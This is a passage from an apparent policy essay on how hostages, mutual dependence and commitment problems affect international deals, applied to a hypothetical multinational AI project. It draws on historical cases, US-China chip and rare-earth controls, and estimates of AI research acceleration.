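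Either stake could become a hostage, but neither is clearly one yet. The Emirates' investment earns ordinary returns, and the terms announced in May 2025 did not require them to forfeit it if chips were diverted. The American government could still freeze it, as it froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. That possibility gives the investment some value as a deterrent, but the government could also use the threat to press the Emirates for other concessions even if they keep to the deal.

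The chips not yet delivered are the stronger deterrent, because the United States can refuse the next export licence without seizing anything or proving a breach, much as the chip state can hold back its yearly batches. The United States can also use this power to demand new concessions from the Emirates once Emirati money is in American buildings and the Emirates' own half-filled campus needs more chips.

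Matching data centres by size does not match each side's stake to what it could gain by breaking the deal. The Emirates might gain far more by giving another power access to the chips than the United States would by cutting off supplies after the money had arrived. Equal stakes might then deter only the United States from breaking the deal. Matching by size does at least let the two sides build in equal steps.

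### What courts add to these deals

For each stake, the table gives the loser and whatever makes the loss happen.

| Stake | Who would lose it, and when | What makes the loss happen | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | Nobody forfeits them, though they lose value if OpenAI does badly | The market | Shared financial interest |
| Unearned AMD shares | OpenAI, if it stops buying or breaks the supply agreement | The warrant's terms, under Delaware law | Partly a hostage, mostly a discount |
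| Cursor's access to OpenAI's models | Cursor, once its owner changed | OpenAI's decision | One-sided dependence |
| Break-up fee | SpaceX, if it did not buy Cursor | The contract, through the courts | Hostage |
| Emirati money in American data centres | The Emirates, if Washington froze it | The American government's decision | Shared financial interest that could become a hostage |
| Chips not yet delivered | The Emirates, if Washington refused licences | The American government's decision | Works like a hostage |

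If AMD wrongly claimed that OpenAI had broken their agreement, OpenAI could ask an American court to restore its shares under the warrant. Without such a court, two states that copied the clause would need a custodian to settle disputes, or stakes that a member loses simply by leaving.

Even a court could not make AMD deliver if Washington banned the export of its chips to a country where OpenAI was building.

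These deals also do not test the temptation that most worries members of a joint AI project, which is to betray a partner in order to use the model. Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's weights and a licence until 2032, so it can use the model without betraying OpenAI. A company that loses such a deal loses money, but a state might fear for its security if a rival had the best model and it did not. Like the earlier survey of distributors, these contracts can show how firms reassure each other when courts are available and the stakes are commercial. They offer little evidence of how large a hostage rival governments would need to give each other.

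Some lessons from these deals do apply to agreements between governments. Microsoft and OpenAI first gave a panel the decision on whether AGI had been reached, then removed that decision from their commercial terms six months later. They may have had several reasons, but even with good lawyers and a shared interest in clarity, they chose fixed dates and a cap on payments over a test of what a model could do. States should expect at least as much trouble with a treaty that ties rights or penalties to a finding that someone has reached AGI. Both revisions also needed each company's consent, so the companies could loosen their commitments without either one breaching them. An agreement between governments could include regular reviews to allow similar changes.

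A government copying the break-up fee would have to change how it is paid. Cursor could rely on SpaceX's promise of $10 billion, but the host state in the valley would need the chip state's money in a custodian's account before it poured the concrete.

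## Mutual dependence between states

When rival states each need goods that the other could stop selling, the prospect of losing those goods works like a hostage, discouraging each from breaking its promises to the other. States seldom back such promises by putting money in a custodian's account. They more often rely on this kind of mutual dependence, which doesn't have to be negotiated. But a supplier can also stop selling when its customer has broken no promise, so the same dependence can be used to extract concessions.

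### Who could bear a break

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) draws on Nazi Germany's trade with smaller European countries to describe two ways in which trade makes a state more powerful. The first is the supply effect, in which the state obtains goods that strengthen it, such as ore and oil for its army. The second is the influence effect, in which its partners come to rely on the trade and it can threaten to cut them off. This influence is greater the more the partners gain from the trade and the harder they would find it to manage without it. At the end of the 1930s, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade.

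Suppose that Bulgaria would have lost 30 if the trade had ended, and Germany 1. Germany could then have threatened to end the trade unless Bulgaria made concessions worth almost 30, and Bulgaria would have had good reason to believe the threat. If Germany had stood to lose 25, Bulgaria could have doubted that Germany would accept that loss to punish it. Dependence therefore restrains two states when a break would badly hurt both, but it gives leverage to a state that would lose little. States with equal stakes can still threaten smaller measures, such as stopping trade for a few weeks.

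In *Power and Interdependence*, Keohane and Nye (1977) distinguish a country's sensitivity from its vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much an outside change hurts the country before it changes its own policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done all it can to adjust. In their example, two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil, so both are equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost and the other has no wells, the second is far more vulnerable, and an oil exporter has more power over it.

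A partner can also be vulnerable without being sensitive. If the chip state stopped its deliveries to the imaginary joint project, a partner with two years' supply in a warehouse would be unaffected for two years, but it would be vulnerable if it still had no way of making chips by then. The size of the hostage that trade provides therefore depends on how long a replacement would take, as well as how much the partners buy from one another.

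### Hubs

Keohane and Nye expected lopsided dependence to even out as more centres of trade and finance appeared. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that the networks behind global finance and communication have instead grown more lopsided. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and a service becomes more useful as more people use it. A few hubs therefore end up handling most of the traffic, as SWIFT does for messages between banks. Companies build these hubs to save money, and governments later find that they can use them against other states.

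A government can use a hub if it has legal authority over it and its domestic laws and institutions allow it to give the necessary orders. It can then watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with bank messages, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch but lacked the domestic institutions to make companies exclude other countries. When it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it threatened to penalize foreign companies even if they had no presence in the United States, and its European allies protested in vain.

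Farrell and Newman acknowledge that goods with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure are unlikely to produce hubs, and that even strong networks resist change only in the short to medium term.

A joint AI project could create a hub of its own. If the finished model runs only at the host's site, the host can refuse service to its partners or read the queries from their ministries and companies. The members could instead run the model at two sites under different governments, though this would weaken security somewhat.

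### Trade agreements and political hold-up

Yarbrough and Yarbrough's *Reciprocity, Bilateralism, and Economic "Hostages"* (1986) extended Williamson's reasoning to trade agreements. A manufacturer that builds a factory to serve one foreign market has made a specific investment, and the foreign government can hold it up by raising a tariff. If both countries have such manufacturers, each government can hurt the other country's manufacturers. On this view, a strict bargain between two countries may support trade that would not otherwise happen, though many economists regard such bargains as a retreat from free trade.

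A government can also exploit another state's trade investment to make demands unrelated to trade. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, calls this a political hold-up problem. A state that foresees such demands may not invest at all, and both countries lose the trade. Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, did invest. An 1875 treaty let its sugar into the United States duty-free, and its plantations expanded enormously to serve American buyers. When the treaty came up for renewal, the United States obtained the exclusive right to use Pearl Harbor as a naval station.

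Carnegie expected the World Trade Organization (WTO) to be most useful to pairs of states that have the most to fear from each other. Using trade data, she found that WTO membership increased trade most between states that differed in power, type of government and alliances. She then looked for evidence that protection from hold-up explained this. Membership also increased trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, such as parts made to one buyer's design, and it increased investment in fixed capital, which its owners cannot easily move.

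Countries often reform their economies when they join the WTO, so some of the extra investment may come from those reforms. But reforms alone would not obviously favour trade with political opposites. The result may also help explain why Rose, an economist, found little sign in 2004 that membership increased trade. An average across all pairs of countries would hide a large effect on some of them.

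The protection has limits. Carnegie (2015), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*, argues that international institutions push coercion into other areas of policy. A host state that had agreed not to raise electricity prices might start delaying visas for its partners' engineers. WTO rules also allow members to restrict trade in defence of their essential security interests. The United States and China both use this exception to justify their export controls, and it would also cover a joint AI project.

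### The European Coal and Steel Community

In 1950, France was expanding its steel industry and needed coal and coke from the Ruhr, in West Germany. The Allies still controlled the Ruhr's output but were gradually restoring West German authority. Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning, proposed placing both countries' coal and steel production under a common High Authority, and the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the plan on 9 May. Schuman said it would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

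West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in 1951 creating the European Coal and Steel Community, which lasted from 1952 to 2002. Its High Authority could tax companies' output, fine them, ask for advance notice of their investment plans and help share out supplies in a serious shortage. France could buy German coal on the same terms as German buyers, who had previously paid less than foreigners. West Germany escaped controls that applied to it alone and joined as an equal. Both countries would therefore lose something if the arrangement collapsed.

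The Schuman Declaration exaggerated when it said that pooling coal and steel would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". The mines and mills remained on national territory, and the High Authority had no police or soldiers. A German government set on war could have quickly taken back control of its steel industry, just as a host state could take over a data centre. The High Authority relied on member states' courts to collect its fines, which worked because the governments respected those courts. Its strongest safeguard was probably information, since a country preparing for war would have needed a great deal of steel, and its partners would have had a good chance of seeing this in the figures before it attacked.

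Historians mostly credit the European Coal and Steel Community with settling a dispute that might have damaged relations between France and West Germany. Milward, in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984), presents it as a bargain based on national interests that served in place of a peace treaty and secured the supplies France needed for reconstruction. Gillingham, in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991), judges it a political success but a disappointment as economic management, because it did little to break up the big Ruhr firms. Neither account shows that pooling coal and steel was enough to keep the peace. American troops were also stationed in West Germany, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and from 1955 both belonged to NATO.

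Coal also quickly lost value as a hostage. It supplied well over half of the six countries' energy in the early 1950s but about a third by the late 1960s, because oil was cheaper. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up at the mines, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the member governments refused. No member left, however. By then the six had founded the European Economic Community and depended on one another for far more than coal. The early exchange of hostages seems to have lasted long enough for other ties to replace it.

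An AI project modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community would gain some of the same protection. Common rules on access would make it harder for one member to demand better terms after others had invested, and members' electricity and chip records could reveal a secret training run, as steel figures could have revealed rearmament. But French steel mills used up their coal and had to keep buying more, whereas a member with a copy of the model would not need to get it again.

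### The International Space Station

The Russian and American halves of the International Space Station depend on each other. Russian engines and cargo ships have provided most of the boosts that keep the station from slowly sinking and burning up in the atmosphere. The American half generates most of the electricity, including much of what the Russian half uses, and has the gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way. Neither government could detach its half and go on using it as before, so the station resembles a jointly owned asset that both owners would lose if they fell out.

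The dependence in transport was mostly one-sided. After the last American space shuttle flew in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only in Russia's Soyuz capsules. The price NASA paid for a seat rose from a little over $20 million in 2008 to about $90 million for a flight in 2020. Rising costs explain some of the increase, but NASA also had no other supplier.

In 2014, Russia annexed Crimea, the United States imposed sanctions, and NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government apart from work on the International Space Station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans send their astronauts up with a trampoline. He also threatened to stop using the station after 2020 and to withhold Russian engines from American military launches. Russia carried out neither threat in full. NASA kept paying Russia to fly its astronauts, and in 2015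 the Russian space agency agreed to operate the station until 2024.

The threats gave American politicians a reason to pay for alternatives. NASA had begun funding private capsules in 2010, but Congress had repeatedly given it less than it requested. In September 2014, NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX up to $6.8 billion in contracts to build crew capsules, and Congress later approved the full $1.24 billion that NASA requested for 2016. SpaceX flew its first astronauts to the station in May 2020. Congress also limited purchases of the Russian engine, and the company that used it ordered a new rocket with an American engine. Russia had leverage over seats for nine years, and the replacement would probably have come later without Rogozin's threats.

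By February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the threats were less effective. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would save the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. He also stopped engine sales, but the American company had already received all the engines it had ordered. In July, the two agencies agreed to exchange seats so that each half of the station would still have crew aboard if one side's capsules were grounded. Russia announced that it would leave after 2024 but later committed to staying until 2028.

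The United States and Russia therefore kept operating the station together after American dependence on Soyuz ended, probably because the structure still needed both halves and because Russia had no other station. Russia's remaining leverage is also shrinking. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and a SpaceX capsule did so in 2024. The same year, NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down.

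A company without a comparable hold on Russia fared much worse. In March 2022, the satellite operator OneWeb had 36 satellites on a Russian rocket in Kazakhstan, ready to launch. The Russian space agency refused to launch them unless OneWeb guaranteed that they would have no military use and the British government sold its shares in the company. OneWeb refused, and the satellites stayed in Kazakhstan. The company bought launches from SpaceX and India instead, and a year later it had enough satellites in orbit to cover the globe.

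Like ITER, the station is a fairly easy test of how mutual dependence would work in an AI project, because it produces research that both countries can share and neither could use it to overpower the other.

### Chips against rare earths

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and chip-making machines. It mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The IEA has also estimated that Chinese controls could endanger $6.5 trillion a year of production that uses these materials, as ANI reported in *US Presses China on Rare Earths Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026).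 The metals are worth a tiny fraction of that, so China could do great damage while losing little revenue from selling them.

In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers took as retaliation for tighter American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) describes a much broader rule from that October, under which companies outside China would have needed Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1 per cent.

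Trump replied by threatening a 100 per cent duty on Chinese goods and a complete ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Within weeks, he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce. Each country had shown that it could seriously harm the other, and both held back from the most harmful measures, much as the theory of mutual dependence predicts.

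The truce removed only some of the controls. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

| What one side withholds | Imposed by | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced AI chips | United States | Not for sale to China |
| Remote use of American chips in other countries' data centres | United States | Operators need a licence above a set amount of computing power |
| Seven rare earths and magnets made with them | China | Exporters need a licence |
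| The wider rare-earth and battery controls of October 2025 | China | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | China | Ban paused until 27 January 2027, except for American military use |

The US rule on remote access to AI chips dates from 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips in one data centre or a group of linked ones. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggesting that this loophole could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 through computing rented abroad.

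China's commerce ministry called the rule a violation of the two presidents' agreement and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the pause on the gallium ban. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that China could have retaliated simply by letting the pause expire. Fear of an American response may have held it back, but Xi also had a leadership congress to prepare for in 2027 and hoped to settle disputes with Trump in person. The case is therefore weak evidence for any single explanation.

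The truce first lasted a year, but its extension lasts only two months, to 10 January 2027. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said China would have to send more rare earths, and faster, before the truce could be renewed, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. VOA expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

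Until the end of 2001, China faced similar uncertainty over tariffs. The United States decided every year whether to keep applying its normal rates to Chinese goods, and critics of China wanted political concessions in return. A manufacturer choosing where to build a factory had to consider that the next vote might raise tariffs. Two-month truces leave anyone who depends on rare earths or American chips with far less time to plan.

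Each government accuses the other of breaking the Busan deal, and no neutral body can settle the dispute. China's compliance is especially hard to judge because officials can approve licences slowly without announcing a ban. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that American rare-earth imports were still almost 75 per cent below their earlier level a year after Busan. 24tv.ua's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026), citing customs data, puts Chinese exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 only about 20 per cent below the average for 2022 to 2024. The two figures have different baselines and may count different products, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Governments that cannot agree on how much metal has crossed a border will have great difficulty agreeing on whether a partner has held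 back its best researchers.

### Paying for substitutes

Both countries are now spending heavily to depend less on each other. In July 2025, the American defence department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company stopped selling concentrate to China that month. *USAR, CRML, UAMY, MP Stocks Drop Premarket* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that another American company began large shipments from a mine in Brazil in October 2026, under a long-term deal backed by the American government. The United States has also signed more than 40 minerals agreements with other countries, most of them not legally binding.

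The United States has been slow to replace Chinese minerals, and its producers are finding magnets and tungsten particularly hard to make in larger quantities. In July 2026, Trump ordered the defence department to stop granting exemptions for Chinese minerals from January 2027, with rare exceptions. Military suppliers then warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines without Chinese materials, and officials told them that exceptions would be available, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Interfax's *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая* (2026).

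China's substitutes for American chips have had longer to develop. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after the first American bans in 2022, and Huawei's are good enough for many uses, though still behind Nvidia's. The article also reports that some American officials concluded that a total ban was helping Huawei. In December 2025, the United States therefore approved sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, partly to slow China's drive for independence.

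The Chinese government was already turning away American chips that it could buy. According to a Reuters report cited in PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, in November 2025 the government told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and told those less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips already installed. China was accepting slower machines to escape American pressure later.

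Neither China nor the United States has ended its dependence on the other yet. China still relies on American chips that its companies rent abroad, and the United States still lets its arms makers buy Chinese minerals. This mutual dependence may be the main reason the truce has survived a year of accusations from both sides.

### How a threat wears out

In all these cases, dependence gave a state power over its partner for as long as the partner lacked a substitute. Threatening to use that power encouraged the partner to find one. A threat has this effect even if the supplier never carries it out.

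Suppose that state A supplies state B with a material. If A cut off the supply, B would lose 10 a year for the four years it would take to build a replacement, or 40 in total. B could build a spare plant in advance for 12, but this is worth doing only if B thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 12/40, or 30 per cent. While relations are calm, B puts the chance at 5 per cent. Its expected loss is only 2, so it does not build and remains dependent. Then A threatens to stop deliveries and wins a concession. If B now puts the chance at 50 per cent, its expected loss is 20, and it starts to build. After two years, a cut-off would cost B only 20, and after four years almost nothing.

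A can slow this down by continuing to sell a second-best version. If that reduced B's yearly loss from 10 to 4, B would lose only 16 in total from a cut-off of the best version, and the spare plant would be worth building only if B thought the chance of a cut-off was above 75 per cent. The American officials who favoured selling the H200 to China reasoned along these lines. The drawback for A is that it holds a smaller hostage, because B has less to lose.

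Low prices can have the same effect, as they did after an earlier dispute over rare earths. In 2010, during a quarrel over a fishing boat, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for several weeks. Prices soared, and investors poured money into Molycorp, the company that then owned the American mine. When prices fell again, the mine could not compete, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Japan kept supporting an Australian producer and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Even so, the Center for Strategic and International Studies names Japan and the United States as the two countries hit hardest by China's current controls. Fear of losing supply starts the search for substitutes, but new producers need financial support after the fear subsides, which explains the guaranteed price for MP Materials.

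A threatened state may also respond with force. Copeland (2014), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argues that dependence favours peace when states expect trade to continue, and makes war more likely when they expect to lose it. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941. Within months, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. A cut-off is therefore most dangerous when the target has no peaceful way to replace the lost supply, which is also when the cut-off exerts the most pressure.

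The members of a joint AI project should save their strongest threats for the most serious breaches. In the Forethought plan, the Netherlands and Japan could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the United States seized the project. If they used the same threat to win a dispute over voting shares or tariffs, the United States would have a strong reason to pay for its own machines, and the threat might be gone when the others needed it. The treaty could list the few breaches that justify stopping supplies and guarantee deliveries at an agreed price in all other cases. This guarantee would give each member less reason to pay for a substitute, although a member already planning to leave would still build one in secret.

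## What a sharp capability gain does to the bargain

The United States needed nine years to stop depending on Russian space capsules. A member of a joint AI project might stop depending on its partners within months if its own AI systems learned to do what the partners contribute. A capability gain is sharp if it is large enough to change a member's exit value, which is what the member could get by leaving. The members would have fixed their shares and the size of their hostages before the gain, so the terms would no longer match their exit values.

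### Powell's condition

Two states that know everything about each other can still go to war, as Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so there is always some division that both would prefer to war. They may fight anyway because neither can bind itself to respect that division later.

Suppose one side is weak now but will soon be strong. To stop its partner from attacking now, the rising side must offer at least as much as the partner could secure by force. It can hand over everything the two sides produce in the current period. From later periods, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it took as much as it could seize by then, because everyone knows it will not settle for less. If the two amounts together are less than the partner could secure by force now, no credible promise will satisfy the partner,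 and it attacks.

Powell condenses this into an inequality. Let r₁ be what the rising side could secure by force today and r₂ what it could secure in the next period. Let d be what the declining side could secure today, T everything there is to divide, and δ again the value of the next period relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

δr₂ − r₁ > T − (r₁ + d).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties save by agreeing instead of fighting. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because a large shift spread over many periods may never exceed the surplus in any one of them.

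In one version of the model, the states fight over territory, and one state's chance of winning a war rises once. If war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, very patient states fight when that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough to make them fight.

Members of a joint project can break it up instead of going to war. In the three-member example, A supplies chips, B supplies sites and power, C supplies data and researchers, and the project is worth 270. Half of this value arrives during construction and half afterwards, with hostages left aside for now. A could make 40 alone, while B and C could seize A's chips, which stand on B's land, and make 160 together. A break-up would waste 70, so nobody wants one.

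B and C then learn that A is close to an advance, after which it could make 125 in the second half by leaving. A can offer them all 135 from the first half but only 10 from the second, because it would leave rather than accept less than 125. The total of 145 is less than B and C would get by seizing the chips now. The amount A can secure has risen by 85, which is more than the surplus of 70.

If A had already posted a hostage that it valued at 20, it would get only 105 by leaving in the second half. A could then credibly offer its partners 165, and they would have no reason to seize the chips. A therefore benefits from its own hostage, as Raub's trustee does. For the partners to feel safe today, the stay condition must hold for the S, X and K that A will have after the gain.

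Powell also considers concessions that make the other side stronger. Building on Fearon's work, he explains that states in such a model keep adjusting peacefully as long as each small concession changes their strength only slightly. Bargaining can fail if one concession causes a jump in strength, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river crossing might. Handing over a full copy of the finished weights could have the same effect in an AI project.

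Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause war in this way are extremely rare. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon transform the balance of power between nations, but it is less reassuring about a joint project, where a member's exit value can jump the day it copies a file.

### Effects on S, X and K

A capability gain can raise S, raise X or reduce K, depending on who has the new capability and what it replaces.

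If the members share the gain, staying becomes more valuable to all of them. Suppose A's engineers find a way to train a model with half the chips. If they use it in the project's next training run, everyone gets a better model.

If A keeps the method to itself, A's exit value rises instead. It can train a stronger model at home than its partners expect while still taking its share of the project's results. This differs from the rent-seeking described earlier, in which a member spends effort on its bargaining position and adds nothing useful, because the discovery is valuable and the only question is who gets to use it.

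The gain also lowers the value of any hostage that AI can replace. Researchers A has sent to the valley are a hostage because A would miss them, but A would miss them less if its systems could do much of their work. Expert-labelled data loses value if a model can produce and check its own examples. Chips hold their value better, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that controls on computing power only work for a time, because better algorithms reduce how much is needed to reach a given capability.

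The same advance reduces A's need for C's researchers and data, so losing them does A less harm. This raises A's exit value further, and C's threat to withdraw its staff will no longer deter A.

Money may also become less effective as a hostage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift problem", in which a sum that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a state whose economy AI has transformed, and a "type shift problem", in which a state's intentions change along with its power, or its leaders are replaced, so an assurance that was sincere when given may be worth little later.

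In their model, a state gains no credibility by paying an up-front cost that doesn't depend on what it does later. An aggressive state would pay it too, to avoid resistance until it is strong, and the payment would not restrain it afterwards. A penalty that falls only on betrayal can work, but it must be at least as large as the gain from betrayal. This is the stay condition again, except that the gain may now be enormous.

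### How long the three-member project would hold

With the inputs split, A has a staying value of 90, an exit value of 40 and a hostage worth 20. It leaves once its exit value passes 110, or 2.75 times the original. The last column of the table shows how long that would take if exit value doubled every four months.

| Change to A's position | S | K | A leaves when X passes | Multiple of 40 | Months |
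|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only X rises | 90 | 20 | 110 | 2.75 | 5.8 |
| Staying value also doubles | 180 | 20 | 200 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Hostage also shrinks to 5 | 90 | 5 | 95 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Both | 180 | 5 | 185 | 4.6 | 8.8 |

These figures are illustrative. The four-month doubling time comes from estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and exit value may not double when task length does. A system that can work alone for two days instead of one might add almost nothing to what A could earn outside the project, or it might add a great deal if the experiments that C's researchers used to run take two days.

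Pairs of members are much less stable than A alone. A and C could make 200 by leaving together, or 160 after losing their hostages, compared with 180 if they stay. If A's advance adds only as much to the pair's exit value as to A's own, the pair would leave once A's exit value had risen from 40 to 60, a little over two months at the assumed rate. If the pair's exit value rose 2.75 times, A and C would need combined hostages of 370 to stay, which is more than the whole project is worth. Hostages that are more than sufficient at signing may therefore be barely sufficient a few weeks later.

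### Leaving before the break

If B and C expect A to leave in month six, they will cut their contributions before then. B will stop paying for improvements that take a year to repay their cost, and C will call its best researchers home. Suppose this cuts A's staying value from 90 to 60. A then leaves once its exit value passes 80, which happens in month four. B and C can foresee that too, so they cut back sooner and the expected date of the break moves earlier again, a process game theorists call unravelling.

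Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same logic between countries. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. Both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates, so the declining state may go to war before then.

Unravelling is strongest when everyone knows the date of the break, because nobody has future cooperation to protect in the last round. An uncertain date weakens it. In the earlier repeated example, a member that could leave with the weights and make 18 a round stayed only if its patience δ was at least 0.71. Suppose that in each round there is some chance that a private advance will end the project whatever the members do. Members then give less weight to the future, but one with a δ of 0.9 would still cooperate if the chance were up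 to about 21 per cent a round. If leaving brought it only 8 a round, it would cooperate at up to about 67 per cent.

Uncertainty can also make members act early. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, argues that states will probably recognise a decisive advance in AI only in hindsight, which tempts rivals to strike before they are sure. In Powell's analysis of surprise attacks, this temptation can be hard to resist because a side that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to strike first. If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, no division satisfies two patient sides once striking first, rather than second, improves a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. In a joint project, the first member to copy the weights or seize the chips might have such an advantage.

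*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go to war over a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine. These reasons are less reassuring inside a joint project, where a partner can easily act early. A government that would never bomb a data centre might still deliberately take three weeks to repair the power line that supplies it.

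### How fast AI is improving

The four-month doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months.

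METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models still do poorly on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

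Data from ordinary work suggest slower progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated. Work data probably reflect exit value better than test scores do, because a member that leaves has to do real work with its AI. But the data come from only two companies and depend on which tasks employees choose to give to AI.

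The most detailed study of a single developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their estimate rests partly on an index of many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4.

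Anthropic had been more cautious. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but still did not claim a sustained doubling. METR's higher figure partly reflects models that Anthropic had not released.

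METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because the staff answered quickly and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real progress, though further automation could make it an underestimate. On a naive extrapolation, which assumes that a trend measured over one year will hold for another, thezvi expects AI that improves itself without human help in less than a year.

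METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The likely causes are therefore better methods, better data and better use of the same chips, none of which a rival can easily see from outside.

This doesn't show that one member of a joint project would pull ahead of the others. If every member's AI improved equally fast, the project could prosper. But if progress doubled in speed, a six-month lead, such as the best closed models may have over open ones, would contain as much improvement as a one-year lead did before.

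### Sharing advances at once

Members can require one another to bring every advance into the project within, say, a month, to keep a gain from raising one member's exit value while leaving everyone's staying value unchanged. If A's staying and exit values grow in proportion, A never has a reason to leave alone, because its staying value started at more than twice its exit value. A and C would leave together only once all the values had more than doubled.

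As with any finished model, the members would do better to use the result at a central site than to hand out copies, because copies would raise their exit values.

An obligation to share also reduces the reward for discovery. If A's advance adds 90 to the project's value and the three members split the gain equally, A gets only 30. A bonus for the member that made the advance would give that member more reason to disclose it.

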